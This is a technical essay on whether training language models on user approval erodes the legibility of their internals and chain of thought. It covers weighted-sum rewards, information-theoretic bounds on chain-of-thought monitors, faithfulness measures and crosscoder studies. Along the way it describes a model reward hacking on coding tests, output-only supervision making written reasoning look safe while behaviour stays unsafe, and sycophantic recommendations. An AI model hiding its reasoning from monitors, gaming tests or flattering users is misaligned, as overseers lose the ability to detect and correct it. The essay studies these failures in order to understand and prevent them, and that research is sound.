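- *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs in every pass through the data. The counts did not correlate well with how the networks performed.
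- *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) found that gradients from different examples were no better aligned than gradients from different tasks.

Given the last result, a low cosine between satisfaction and legibility may be unremarkable. To find out, researchers would have to compare it with the cosine between two batches of conversations scored only for satisfaction.

They would also have to compute both gradients on the same conversations. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) shows why in networks that predict the properties of molecules. When every task used the same molecules, gradient similarity correlated at 0.94 with an empirical measure of how the tasks were related. The correlation declined as the tasks shared fewer molecules, because the gradients increasingly reflected differences between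 the molecules. Similarly, a satisfaction gradient from shopping advice and a legibility gradient from maths problems could differ just because the prompts differ.

### A rater who sees only the output

Even if a rater gives identical answers the same score, approval and legibility can still be correlated, because the internals affect the answer and the answer affects the score. Suppose a developer has trained 100 networks:

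| | Readable internals | Tangled internals |
|---|---|---|
| Polished answers | 10 | 40 |
| Plain answers | 40 | 10 |

The rater approves of 90% of the networks with polished answers and 30% of those with plain answers, whatever their internals. On average, 39 of the 50 tangled networks win approval, but only 21 of the 50 readable ones. If the developer keeps the approved networks, 65% of them will be tangled, up from 50%. If the readable networks had been the ones more likely to give polished answers, the same rater would have favoured them. The effect of selection depends on which internals tend to produce the answers that raters like, and we can't infer that from the fact that the rater doesn't consider internals.

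A reward can alter reasoning text that it never scores. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training a model against a monitor of only its outputs can make its written reasoning look safe when its behaviour is unsafe.

Skalse and colleagues' framework implies that a reward on outputs cannot favour a readable network over an unreadable one that behaves identically. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out exactly which goals amount to maximising a sum of scalar rewards. It defines a goal as a preference over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions.

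Their framework does allow a reward for legibility, because the histories can consist of what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes. If a designer records a probe's reading after every answer, that reading becomes part of the history, so a reward can depend on legibility as the probe measures it.

### What a weighted sum can reach

The simplest way to use a legibility score is to train on S + λL, where the weight λ is how much satisfaction the developer would give up for one more unit of legibility. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes fixed weighted sums as typical for language models with several objectives. For instance, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the reward for the language model Kimi k1.5 combined verifiable rewards, learned reward models and a length reward with an explicit weight.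 A persistent difficulty with such sums is that one component can dominate the gradient.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) shows how developers can choose the weight of a bonus added to a main reward. The researchers trained search agents on answer quality plus 0.25 times their progress in retrieving information. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so a perfect answer always outranks a worthless one, but retrieval can decide between answers of similar quality. Before using the combined reward, they applied several weights to thousands of saved attempts and checked how often the bonus reversed the ranking of two attempts.

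A legibility bonus could work the same way. With λ = 0.25, an answer with satisfaction 0.8 and legibility 0.1 scores 0.825, while one with satisfaction 0.7 and legibility 0.9 scores 0.925. The more legible answer gets the higher reward even though users like it slightly less. When users like all the answers equally, only the bonus separates their scores, so training can raise legibility without lowering satisfaction.

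A model is Pareto-optimal if no other available model does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. The set of such models is the Pareto frontier. Suppose a developer can build only three models: A has satisfaction 1 and legibility 0, B has 0 and 1, and C has 0.4 and 0.4. All three are on the frontier. But no value of λ makes C the best:

| λ | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
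| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | A and B |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | B |

C, at (0.4, 0.4), would need λ above 1.5 to beat A and below 0.67 to beat B, so no λ selects it. It lies below the straight line from A to B, on a non-convex part of the frontier. If C scored 0.6 on both goals, any λ between 0.67 and 1.5 would select it. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) gives the general rule that weighted sums find solutions only on the convex part of the frontier.

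If the attainable set is convex, a weighted sum can reach any point on the frontier with the right weights, as *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning and Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2021) notes. According to *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), no algorithm can outperform well-chosen weights in a convex problem if training runs to convergence. But training a neural network is not generally a convex problem, and *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that weighted sums can miss parts of the frontier even for two-layer linear networks. The loss may be small in practice, since *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* cites results in which methods that reduce gradient conflicts did no better than simple weighted sums.

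A developer might try to fill the dent by using a coin flip to send each query to A or B. Average satisfaction and average legibility are then both 0.5, which beats C on both counts. This works for rewards on behaviour, because the average reward of a mixture is the average of its parts. For legibility the average is misleading, because an observer can read the network behind only half of the answers. If the observer is looking for recommendations that a buyer's hint caused, all of them might come from the unreadable network.

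The developer could instead train one network to reproduce the mixture's outputs. But outputs don't determine internals, so this network's legibility could be 0.5, 0 or 1. Averaging the weights doesn't average legibility either. In the example with L = θ₂ − θ₁², a network with θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 0 and another with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0 both have legibility −1, but a network with their average weights has legibility 0.

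Another option is to set a floor and maximise satisfaction among models with legibility of at least, say, 0.3. This rule selects model C. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a scalar reward that depends only on the current state and action usually can't reproduce this kind of rule. Such a reward can rank all policies the way a multi-objective rule does only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. A floor meets this condition only in trivial cases, such as when every policy is above it.

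The theorem limits which complete rankings of policies a scalar reward can express, but for any single stationary, deterministic policy, some scalar reward makes that policy optimal. Skalse and Abate study complete rankings because training in complex environments seldom finds the optimum, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. In convex problems, there is a λ for which the best policy above the floor also maximises S + λL. The developer has to find that λ, and it may change whenever the model or the prompts do.

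Comparisons are a poor basis for setting λ because they don't record how strong a preference is. Suppose a model has to use the same style of explanation for three queries. Vivid explanations are worth 1, 1 and 0 to the user, and candid ones are worth 0.8 each time. Candid explanations are worth more in total, 2.4 against 2, but lose two of the three comparisons. Zhao and colleagues construct a similar case, in which preference training rejects a good compromise because it never ranks first. They add that a few graded ratings can largely solve the problem. The number of ratings needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

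### The dispute over scalar reward

A disagreement about whether a single number can adequately specify what a system should do underlies these technical results. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising one reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs to perceive nuts, remember where it hid them and plan where to hide more. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness, or perhaps its user's positive feedback, would need to understand language and people.

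They hold that a scalar reward can already represent weighted combinations of objectives. They treat multi-objective learning as a specialised problem and argue that a solution to the general problem will also solve its special cases.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that methods for vector rewards are instead the more general ones, because a scalar is a vector with one component. Their mathematical objections are the dent in the frontier and rules that no scalar can represent. One such rule is lexicographic ordering, under which a developer would compare models on legibility first and use satisfaction only to break ties.

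They also object on practical grounds that people rarely choose the right weights at the first attempt and that people's priorities change. A system that has learned about each reward separately can switch to a different trade-off almost immediately, while one that has received only the sum has no basis for adapting.

Vamplew and colleagues also claim that multi-objective systems are more transparent. After a bad outcome, such a system could report which trade-off it had made and what would have happened under a different one. A single-objective system can report little more than that its action maximised its reward. In the grinder example, suppose a model separately estimates how pleased the buyer will be and how good the grinder is. If the expensive grinder scores 0.9 for pleasing the buyer and 0.4 for quality, we have a reason to suspect flattery.

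This advantage is real but limited. The activations that produce the 0.9 could be as tangled as before, and the model might display both estimates without using either to choose. Vamplew and colleagues argue that transparency would be greater but don't measure it, and they concede that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers or reason in ways too complex for people to follow. Current training methods also may not produce separate estimates. *ORPG* (2026), for example, uses a separate policy gradient for each reward during training, but the finished network need not contain separate estimates.

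Silver and colleagues' hypothesis concerns only what a system can do, so it could be true and still leave open whether the system's internals are legible.

Bowling and colleagues give the dispute a precise form. They prove that a scalar reward on each step, with a suitable discount, can represent a goal if and only if the goal satisfies five conditions:

1. Completeness: the person can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
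2. Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Independence: mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which one is better.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal indifference: putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor between 0 and 1.

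The independence condition here concerns preferences, not whether satisfaction and legibility are independent of each other. A fixed exchange rate between satisfaction and legibility can satisfy all five conditions, but a floor on average legibility violates the third, independence. Suppose the floor is 0.5. Policy A has satisfaction 1 and legibility 0.5, and policy B has satisfaction 2 and legibility 0.2, so the rule ranks A higher because B is below the floor. Now mix each policy half and half with policy C, which has satisfaction 0 and legibility 1. The mixture with A has satisfaction 0.5 and legibility 0.75, and the mixture with B has satisfaction 1 and legibility 0.6. Both are above the floor, so the rule ranks the mixture with B higher because it has more satisfaction. Bowling and colleagues use a similar reversal to show why constraints don't fit their conditions.

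One scalar, a weighted sum, is therefore enough for a developer who would accept a little less legibility for enough extra satisfaction. A developer who requires a certain level of legibility, perhaps because a safety check relies on it, needs something else.

### One rater for the answer and its explanation

All of this assumes that the legibility score measures legibility. The cheapest way to score explanations is to have the person who rates the answer also rate the explanation. The errors in the two scores are then unlikely to be independent, because persuasive writing can raise both.

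Let q be the quality of an answer, f the faithfulness of its explanation and b the persuasiveness of the writing. Suppose the rater gives the answer a score of q + b and the explanation a score of f + b. If q, f and b are independent and have equal variance, the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, even though quality and faithfulness are uncorrelated. A developer could easily conclude from the scores that good answers tend to come with faithful explanations.

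If the developer trains on the sum of the scores, the reward is q + f + 2b, so a unit of persuasiveness adds twice as much reward as a unit of faithfulness. Suppose training raises b by 1 and lowers f by 0.5. The answer's score rises by 1 and the explanation's score by 0.5, so the developer sees both improve while the explanations become less faithful. The grinder model's paragraph about build quality could raise both scores in this way.

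Hiring more raters reduces only the errors that they don't share. Suppose each rater's individual error has a variance of 1, and the effect of persuasiveness, which all raters share, also has a variance of 1. Averaging 100 raters reduces the total error variance from 2 to 1.01. Persuasiveness accounts for 1 of that 1.01, and hiring more raters doesn't reduce it.

Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that a rater's preference for a style of reasoning can affect the score of a correct answer. For each of 50 maths and reasoning questions, they selected two correct responses, one in which the model backtracked to check or revise its work and a direct one without backtracking. They asked Gemini 2.0 Pro, a language model standing in for a human rater, which was better. It chose the direct response in a substantial majority of cases, whether its instructions were detailed or minimal. A rater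 with this preference would reward direct reasoning even if the version with backtracking was closer to how the model had reached its answer.

The preference may be reasonable on any one question, since most of the backtracking that Zhao and colleagues found in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 served no purpose. Their experiment used no human raters and did not measure faithfulness, so it shows that such a bias is plausible but not how much it would distort a score for explanations.

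To detect the problem, a developer needs a second measurement whose errors have a different source. The developer could change the buyer's hint, check whether the recommendation changes, and compare the result with the explanation. The outcome doesn't depend on how well the explanation reads. If the test score equals f plus an unrelated error, it falls by 0.5 on average in the example where f fell by 0.5, while both of the rater's scores rise. Replacing the human rater with a language model may not help, because a model that learned to grade from human preferences may also have learned to reward persuasive writing.

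## What can information theory prove about the trade-off?

Information theory measures how much one quantity reveals about another, regardless of how an observer extracts that information. This makes it the obvious place to look for a proof of the impossibility claim, that training can't both substantially raise a satisfaction reward and preserve legibility.

### How much a rating reveals

Entropy measures uncertainty about the value of a variable. If U takes the value u with probability p(u), its entropy is

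H(U) = −Σ p(u) log p(u).

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. If half of all buyers hint at the expensive grinder and half at the cheap one, the hint has an entropy of 1 bit. If 90% hint at the expensive one, the entropy is 0.47 bits, because guessing the expensive one would usually be right.

The mutual information between U and V is the amount by which knowing V reduces uncertainty about U:

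I(U; V) = H(U) − H(U|V),

where H(U|V) is the average entropy of U for someone who knows V. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only if the two variables are independent.

In the previous section's example of a rater and 100 networks, 40 of the 50 tangled networks gave polished answers, but only 10 of the 50 readable ones did. Before seeing any answers, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given network is tangled. Seeing whether its answers are polished reduces this to 0.72 bits, so the answers carry 0.28 bits of information about the mechanism. An observer who learns only whether the rater approved gains 0.10 bits.

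The data-processing inequality guarantees that the second number can't exceed the first. If the mechanism M affects the rating R only through the output O, then

I(M; R) ≤ I(M; O).

No amount of care or expertise lets a rater put more information about the mechanism into the rating than the output contained.

For a given prompt X, the probability of a rating is

P(R | X, M) = Σ P(R | X, O) × P(O | X, M),

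where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The first factor doesn't depend on M, because the rater sees only the prompt and the output. If two mechanisms produce the same outputs with the same probabilities, the second factor is also the same for both. They then earn the same average reward on every prompt, and since the KL penalty depends only on outputs too, the whole training objective has the same value for both. It can't choose between them.

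*STRIDE* (2026) applies a similar argument to rewards for solving problems. A reward of 0 or 1 has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so it can't carry more than 1 bit of information about the correct reasoning steps. Many different lines of reasoning, with different mistakes, receive the same score.

This proves that a satisfaction reward doesn't protect legibility, but it doesn't prove that legibility declines. If readable networks tended to give polished answers, the amounts of information would still be 0.28 and 0.10 bits, but readable networks would get more approval. Mutual information measures the strength of a relationship and has no sign, so it can't by itself show whether training will raise or lower legibility.

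Two networks with identical outputs can receive identical rewards and still change in different ways during training. The usual update multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log probability of the answer, and that gradient depends on the network's internals. The data-processing inequality doesn't address whether these changes tend to make networks more or less readable, because that depends on the optimiser.

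### Counting the bits

A second argument compares the amount of feedback with the size of the network. A choice between two answers has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit, and 100,000 choices carry at most 100,000 bits. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits, more than a million times as many.

The real amount of feedback is smaller. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If each contractor independently matched a shared preference with the same probability, that probability would be about 84%, and each comparison would carry only about 0.36 bits about the preference. The 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine answers also overlap. Nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders, so the ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. Scoring millions more answers with the reward model adds no information about the raters beyond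 what the model learned from their feedback.

Counts of this kind have predicted some experimental results. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes experiments with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. The company trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, with a verifiable reward on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the training provided 320,000 bits. Training the smallest add-on, which had 3 million parameters, worked as well as training all the weights. By the same count, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero received 5.3 million bits over its whole training. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes a method that can shrink the add-on further, to a single trained parameter.

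Both sides can use the bit count. People who expect a trade-off can argue that 100,000 bits are far too few to specify a readable mechanism, so approval can't be what keeps a network legible. Their opponents can reply that this is also far too few to rewrite the mechanisms the network learned in pretraining, so most of its legible structure should survive.

Neither inference is strictly valid. Suppose a developer has two finished networks, one readable and one tangled, and deploys whichever a single rater prefers. The rater's choice carries only one bit, but it can change every weight in the deployed model, and it can select the readable network. If everything else about the training is fixed, B bits of feedback can choose among at most 2ᴮ outcomes, but the number of bits doesn't limit how much those outcomes differ.

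The information needed to select a candidate depends on how many candidates the training procedure already makes available. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives the example of an agent that will face one of K known arcade games. The agent needs at most log K bits to identify the game, whereas identifying an arbitrary complex environment could take an enormous or even infinite number. If a pretrained model already contained 1,024 ways of recommending a grinder, 10 bits would be enough to pick any one of them, whether or not it was readable.

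The speculative essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why the few bits in a reward can have such large effects. Pretraining provides far more information, but most of it concerns the next token and is noise for any particular task, whereas all the information in a reward concerns the task. The essay adds that a small change to a large model's parameters can greatly change its behaviour. A reward still can't teach a model language from scratch, which would take far too many bits, so this kind of training works only when the base model is already close to succeeding.

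The essay assumes the reward is perfectly specified. If the reward is approval, the same few bits just as precisely specify whatever raters like, including agreement with the buyer.

The bit count also omits the text of the answers, so the limit of 100,000 bits applies only to what the raters' choices add. In direct preference optimisation, for example, the update raises the probability of the preferred answer word by word, so the network can learn from the wording as well as from the rater's choice.

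### What a KL penalty limits

A KL penalty limits how far training can move the model's outputs from the original's, but it doesn't directly limit changes to the internals. If the trained model scores higher on the full objective than the starting model, then β × KL can't exceed the gain in average reward. With β = 0.05 and a gain of 1.0, the KL divergence is at most 20 nats.

Under Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability can change by more than √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence in nats. At 0.02 nats, the limit is 10 percentage points, so a model that used to recommend an expensive grinder half of the time could now recommend it at most 60% of the time. At 20 nats, the formula gives more than 100 percentage points, so it no longer restricts how much the probability can change.

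*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a tiny KL divergence doesn't put a similar limit on internals. The paper considers models that score each possible next token by multiplying two vectors, an embedding that the network computes from the text so far and an unembedding that belongs to the token. GPT-2 and many other language models have this form.

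If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every text, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's final embeddings into the other's, so the outputs determine this part of the internals up to that map. A linear probe that reads the buyer's hint from one model's final embeddings could be converted into an equally accurate probe for the other. But the computations that produce those embeddings can still differ.

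It also fails when the match is close but not exact. For any positive KL divergence, however small, Nielsen and colleagues construct two models that differ by no more than that but whose embeddings are far from linearly related. They take one model, reassign its unembedding vectors to different tokens, and move the embeddings so that each text's embedding still points towards the same most likely token. As the unembedding vectors get longer, both models assign that token a probability close to 1 and the KL divergence approaches zero, but the embeddings stay as different as before. The models still assign different relative probabilities to very unlikely tokens, but KL divergence gives these hardly any weight.

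A stricter measure of distance, which compares how log probabilities vary, does bound the difference between the embeddings. A penalty based on such a measure might therefore preserve representations better, although the bound again covers only the last layer.

The construction shows that dissimilar models with similar outputs exist, but it doesn't show that preference training produces them. Training starts from the original model's weights and may stay near them. However, Nielsen and colleagues found large differences between some image classifiers that performed about equally well. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations, which suggests the problem could be milder in large models.

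### What reasoning text can add

The most developed application of information theory to legibility concerns monitors that read a model's chain of thought. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses four variables: the prompt X, the chain of thought Z, the output O and an attribute Y that the monitor must predict. The model writes Z after reading X, then produces O from X and Z. Y depends only on X and O. In the grinder example, Y could be whether the answer recommends the grinder the buyer hinted at.

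They define the uplift δ as the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the chain of thought, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt. They prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

with information in nats. The term I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the chain of thought carries about the attribute beyond what the prompt already reveals. If it is 0.02 nats, the chain of thought can raise accuracy by at most √0.04, or 0.2.

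The proof starts with the best monitor, which always guesses the most likely value of Y, so its accuracy is the probability of that value. Reading the chain of thought can raise that accuracy by at most the total difference between the probabilities of Y with and without Z. Pinsker's inequality bounds that difference using the KL divergence, whose average over prompts and chains of thought equals I(Y; Z | X).

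The bound is twice as large as it needs to be, because two probability distributions can differ on any single value by at most half their total difference. With that correction, 0.02 nats of mutual information limits the uplift to at most 0.1. A simple example comes close to this limit. Suppose the model follows the hint half the time, and the chain of thought lets the best monitor guess correctly 60% of the time. The uplift is then 0.1, and the mutual information is about 0.0201 nats.

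An upper bound doesn't guarantee any uplift. Suppose the model follows the hint 90% of the time, and its reasoning text shows whether the chance in a given case is 95% or 85%. The text is informative, but the best guess is "follows the hint" either way, so the uplift is zero.

A low I(Y; Z | X) doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become hard to oversee. In one coding test, Anwar and colleagues trained a model only on whether its code passed two visible tests, and it cheated on about 96% of tasks. The estimated mutual information between its reasoning and its output was close to zero, yet a monitor was right 92% of the time. A monitor that always answered "cheating" would have been right even more often. Preference training can also lower I(Y; Z | X) this way, because it can turn a modest preference into a near-certainty. If the grinder model goes from following hints half of the time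 to following them 99% of the time, the upper limit on I(Y; Z | X) falls from 0.69 to 0.06 nats because Y is more predictable.

### Why informative reasoning may not be enough

It is often easier to measure how much the reasoning reveals about the output as a whole than about a particular attribute. Anwar and colleagues relate the two by an exact formula:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

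This equation follows from the assumption that Y depends only on the prompt and the output, so the chain of thought gives no further information about Y once both are known. The left side is the information the chain of thought gives about the output. The terms on the right split this into information about the attribute and information about everything else in the output.

Neither term on the right can be negative, so if the reasoning contains no information about the output, it contains none about the attribute, and a monitor gains nothing by reading it. Information about the output is necessary for uplift but not sufficient. For example, the grinder model might use its chain of thought only to decide whether to write a list or a paragraph. The reasoning would then contain up to 1 bit of information about the output and none about whether the recommendation follows the hint.

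This qualifies the argument that reasoning text must be informative on hard tasks because the model uses it as working memory. If the model needs the text to produce the answer, I(O; Z | X) is positive, but the text could still contain no information about the attribute the monitor is meant to detect. A positive value also does not show that the model needed the text, since a rationalisation of an answer it had already chosen would also predict the output. Anwar and colleagues have nevertheless used I(O; Z | X) as a training reward, with some success in keeping monitors accurate.

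The bound on δ assumes an ideal monitor that knows exactly how the model turns reasoning into answers. A practical monitor has to estimate this, and it also has to judge the attribute. Its accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2ε), where ε is no greater than the sum of two errors:

- **Information gap:** the monitor misjudges which output will follow from the reasoning. For example, the model might write "robust" whenever it intends to please the buyer, and the monitor might take the word literally.
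- **Elicitation error:** the monitor misjudges the attribute even if it knows the output. For example, it might know that the answer will recommend the expensive grinder but fail to notice that the buyer hinted at it.

If these errors are 0.01 and 0.03 nats, the monitor's accuracy could be up to √0.08, or about 0.28, below the ideal. If the monitor is a copy of the model, it predicts outputs perfectly and the information gap disappears. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, because current models have little ability to hide reasoning in a private code. They count cases where monitors are misled by rationalisations as elicitation error. A satisfaction reward could plausibly increase this error by encouraging persuasive explanations, but the theorem describes the error without predicting that training will increase it.

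### Information that nobody can use

Mutual information differs from legibility because legibility depends on the observer's tools. Suppose two units in a network each take the value 0 or 1. The first is random, and the second matches it if the buyer hints at the cheap grinder and differs from it if the buyer hints at the expensive one. Together the units carry the full bit about the hint, so a probe that compares them is always right, but a probe that reads only one does no better than chance. If training replaced a single unit that stored the hint with this pair, mutual information would stay at 1 bit but the hint would become harder to read.

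An ideal monitor that reads only the chain of thought can never beat an ideal monitor that reads the output, because the attribute being monitored depends on the output. Anwar and colleagues note that in practice, reading the chain of thought sometimes works better, since the reasoning may openly state something that a limited monitor would struggle to work out from finished code. They describe this as a difference in usable information, which counts only what a given class of observers can extract. Further computation can increase usable information, so the data-processing inequality doesn't apply to it in general. A theorem about legibility would have to be about usable information and specify the observers and their tools.

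### Faithfulness as information flow

Anwar and colleagues doubt that their framework covers properties of the computation itself. In the grinder example, the prompt and output are enough to determine whether the answer recommends the hinted grinder, but not whether the hint caused the recommendation, since a network that compared the grinders' motors could write the same words. The bound on δ therefore applies to monitorability but not directly to faithfulness.

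Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, approach faithfulness by asking whether information travels from the prompt to the answer through the chain of thought or around it. In the notation used above, with O as the answer, they require three properties:

- **Sufficiency:** H(O | Z) is low, so the reasoning is enough to predict the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(X; O | Z) is close to zero, so the prompt adds little about the answer for someone who has read the reasoning.
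- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Researchers can estimate sufficiency and completeness from recorded text, but they have to intervene to test necessity. The three properties are logically independent. For example, reasoning can predict an answer without causing it, and it can affect the answer while leaving out parts of the prompt that also affect it.

Suppose that half of the buyers hint at each grinder and that the model always recommends the one they hint at. Here is how three styles of reasoning would score:

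| Reasoning text | H(O given Z) | I(X; O given Z) | Names the hint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General remarks about burrs and motors | 1 bit | 1 bit | No |
| Praise for the hinted grinder's build quality | 0 | 0 | No |
| "The buyer wants the expensive one" (or the cheap one) | 0 | 0 | Yes |

General remarks fail both tests, which correctly exposes a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. But praise for build quality passes both, because it reveals which grinder the model will recommend. It can also pass the test of necessity, because if the model follows its own reasoning, replacing the paragraph with praise for the other grinder will change the recommendation. All the information then flows through the chain of thought, but the stated reason is still false. The three properties are useful evidence against a hidden shortcut, but they don't guarantee that the chain of thought is faithful in the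 sense that it names the factors that caused the output.

They are also difficult to measure. Jia and colleagues compared two open reasoning models on science questions where an inserted hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. An entropy-based measure of sufficiency ranked the models in the same order, as did measures based on how sensitive the answer was to each part of the text. A KL-based measure of necessity ranked them in the wrong order. A related measure of completeness became unreliable when the model was nearly certain of its answer, which heavy training on a reward often causes.

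### What a trade-off theorem would need

To prove a trade-off from these results, we need a premise that links higher approval to lower legibility. One candidate is the scarcity premise, now measured in bits. Under this premise, capacity is already full, so using more bits for approval leaves fewer for legible information.

Simple counts suggest that capacity probably isn't scarce in written reasoning. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a chain of thought of 200 tokens could carry up to about 3,300 bits, and disclosing which grinder the buyer hinted at takes one bit. Capacity could become scarce if developers penalise length. In a longer version of their paper, Anwar and colleagues found that training a model with a length penalty made its reasoning less complete, but that experiment didn't reward approval.

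The evidence on weights is mixed. The 100,000 bits from raters would fill less than a millionth of an 8-billion-parameter model, but pretraining may have left little room for them. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 has about 3 bits of capacity for each token of its training data, roughly what it would need to store everything it could learn from the training signal. Both the calculation and its figures are rough, and the estimate doesn't show that a network has to give up readable structure to learn what raters like.

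Activations also have plenty of raw capacity. A network that represents each token with 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits per token at each layer. If anything is scarce, it is more likely to be the number of features that a simple probe can read without interference from other features. A proof of the trade-off would therefore have to start from a limit on this usable capacity and show that earning approval takes up capacity that legibility needs.

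A different premise gives an exact result for any property L that depends only on the text a model writes, such as whether its reasoning is in plain English. At the optimum of the standard RLHF objective, where the reward increases the odds of each answer in proportion to exp(r/β),

d E[L] / d(1/β) = Cov(r, L).

Weakening the KL penalty thus lowers the average of L when the reward and L covary negatively across the model's current answers, and raises it when they covary positively. If the covariance stayed negative throughout training, higher approval would always come with less readable text. This would be a trade-off theorem for reasoning text that the reward affects, but not for activations or faithfulness, because neither depends on the text alone.

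Both premises are empirical claims about particular models and raters. Neither Anwar and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues prove either premise, and there seems to be no published proof that either holds for a satisfaction reward in a language model.

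## What does reward training change inside a language model?

Several studies from 2026 compare a model's internals before and after training. Most concern reinforcement learning on a verifiable reward, usually for correct answers to maths problems, so their findings apply more to reward training in general than to training on approval.

They also tend to measure how much the internals change, not whether people can still read them. Suppose a probe detects the buyer's hint in the grinder model's activations, and the developer then trains the model further. If the activations hardly change, the probe will still work, but this doesn't show whether it would work after a larger change. If the activations do change, the old probe may fail even though a new one, fitted to the new activations, can still detect the hint. A model can also be unreadable before training and stay that way without changing.

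### How a crosscoder compares two models

Researchers can't simply train one sparse autoencoder on each model and compare the results, because each autoencoder numbers its features arbitrarily. Feature 2,026 in one has no particular relation to feature 2,026 in the other. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one set of features for both models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, use it as follows:

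1. They run the same text through the starting model and the trained model and record the activations at one layer, a₀ and a₁, for each token.
2. An encoder turns both sets of activations into a single list of feature values, f = ReLU(E₀a₀ + E₁a₁ + b). E₀, E₁ and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. Two decoders reconstruct each model's activations from this shared list. The reconstructions are D₀f + c₀ and D₁f + c₁.
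4. Training minimises the squared errors of both reconstructions plus a penalty, γ × Σ fₖ(‖D₀ₖ‖ + ‖D₁ₖ‖). D₀ₖ and D₁ₖ are the columns that belong to feature k in the two decoders. The penalty makes every active feature costly, so the crosscoder learns to use only a few at a time.
5. For each feature, they compare the sizes of its two columns by computing |D₁ₖ| / (|D₀ₖ| + |D₁ₖ|), where |D| is the sum of the absolute values of a column's entries.

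If the feature for the buyer's hint has columns of size 3 in both decoders, its score is 0.5, and the two models share it. If the sizes are 0.5 and 4.5, the score is 0.9, and the feature belongs mostly to the trained model. A score near 0 means the feature has nearly disappeared from the trained model.

The score compares the sizes of the columns but ignores their directions. A feature with the column (3, 0) in the starting model and (0, 3) in the trained one scores 0.5, although a probe that reads only the first coordinate would no longer detect it. The penalty can also make a feature look exclusive to one model when it isn't, as Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*.

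### Few new features after training on correct answers

Shi and colleagues trained two versions of each of three open models, Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the Qwen models they used 47,000 maths problems. One version learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. The other learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated complete solutions written by a larger model. They then trained crosscoders on the middle layer, using 400 million tokens of reasoning and general text.

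Most features scored close to 0.5 after both kinds of training. After supervised fine-tuning, a substantial number scored above 0.8 and others fell close to 0, but after reinforcement learning very few came near either extreme. Shi and colleagues show these results as distributions, without counts. A crosscoder trained on all three versions of a model at once showed the same pattern for both Qwen models.

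Reinforcement learning might have changed the model so little because its learning rate was 50 times lower than the one used for supervised fine-tuning. The training material was also very different. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce another model's reasoning, while reinforcement learning only rewarded it for getting the answer right. The KL penalty can't explain the small change, because Shi and colleagues set it to zero.

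Shi and colleagues then looked for features that help a model with tasks outside its training. They took questions from five general tests that the starting model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right, and kept the features that were more active in the trained model on every test. This left 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero in the trained Qwen3-4B made it lose 14% to 46% of its correct answers, depending on the test. Setting them to a high value in the starting model corrected 21% to 38% of its errors.

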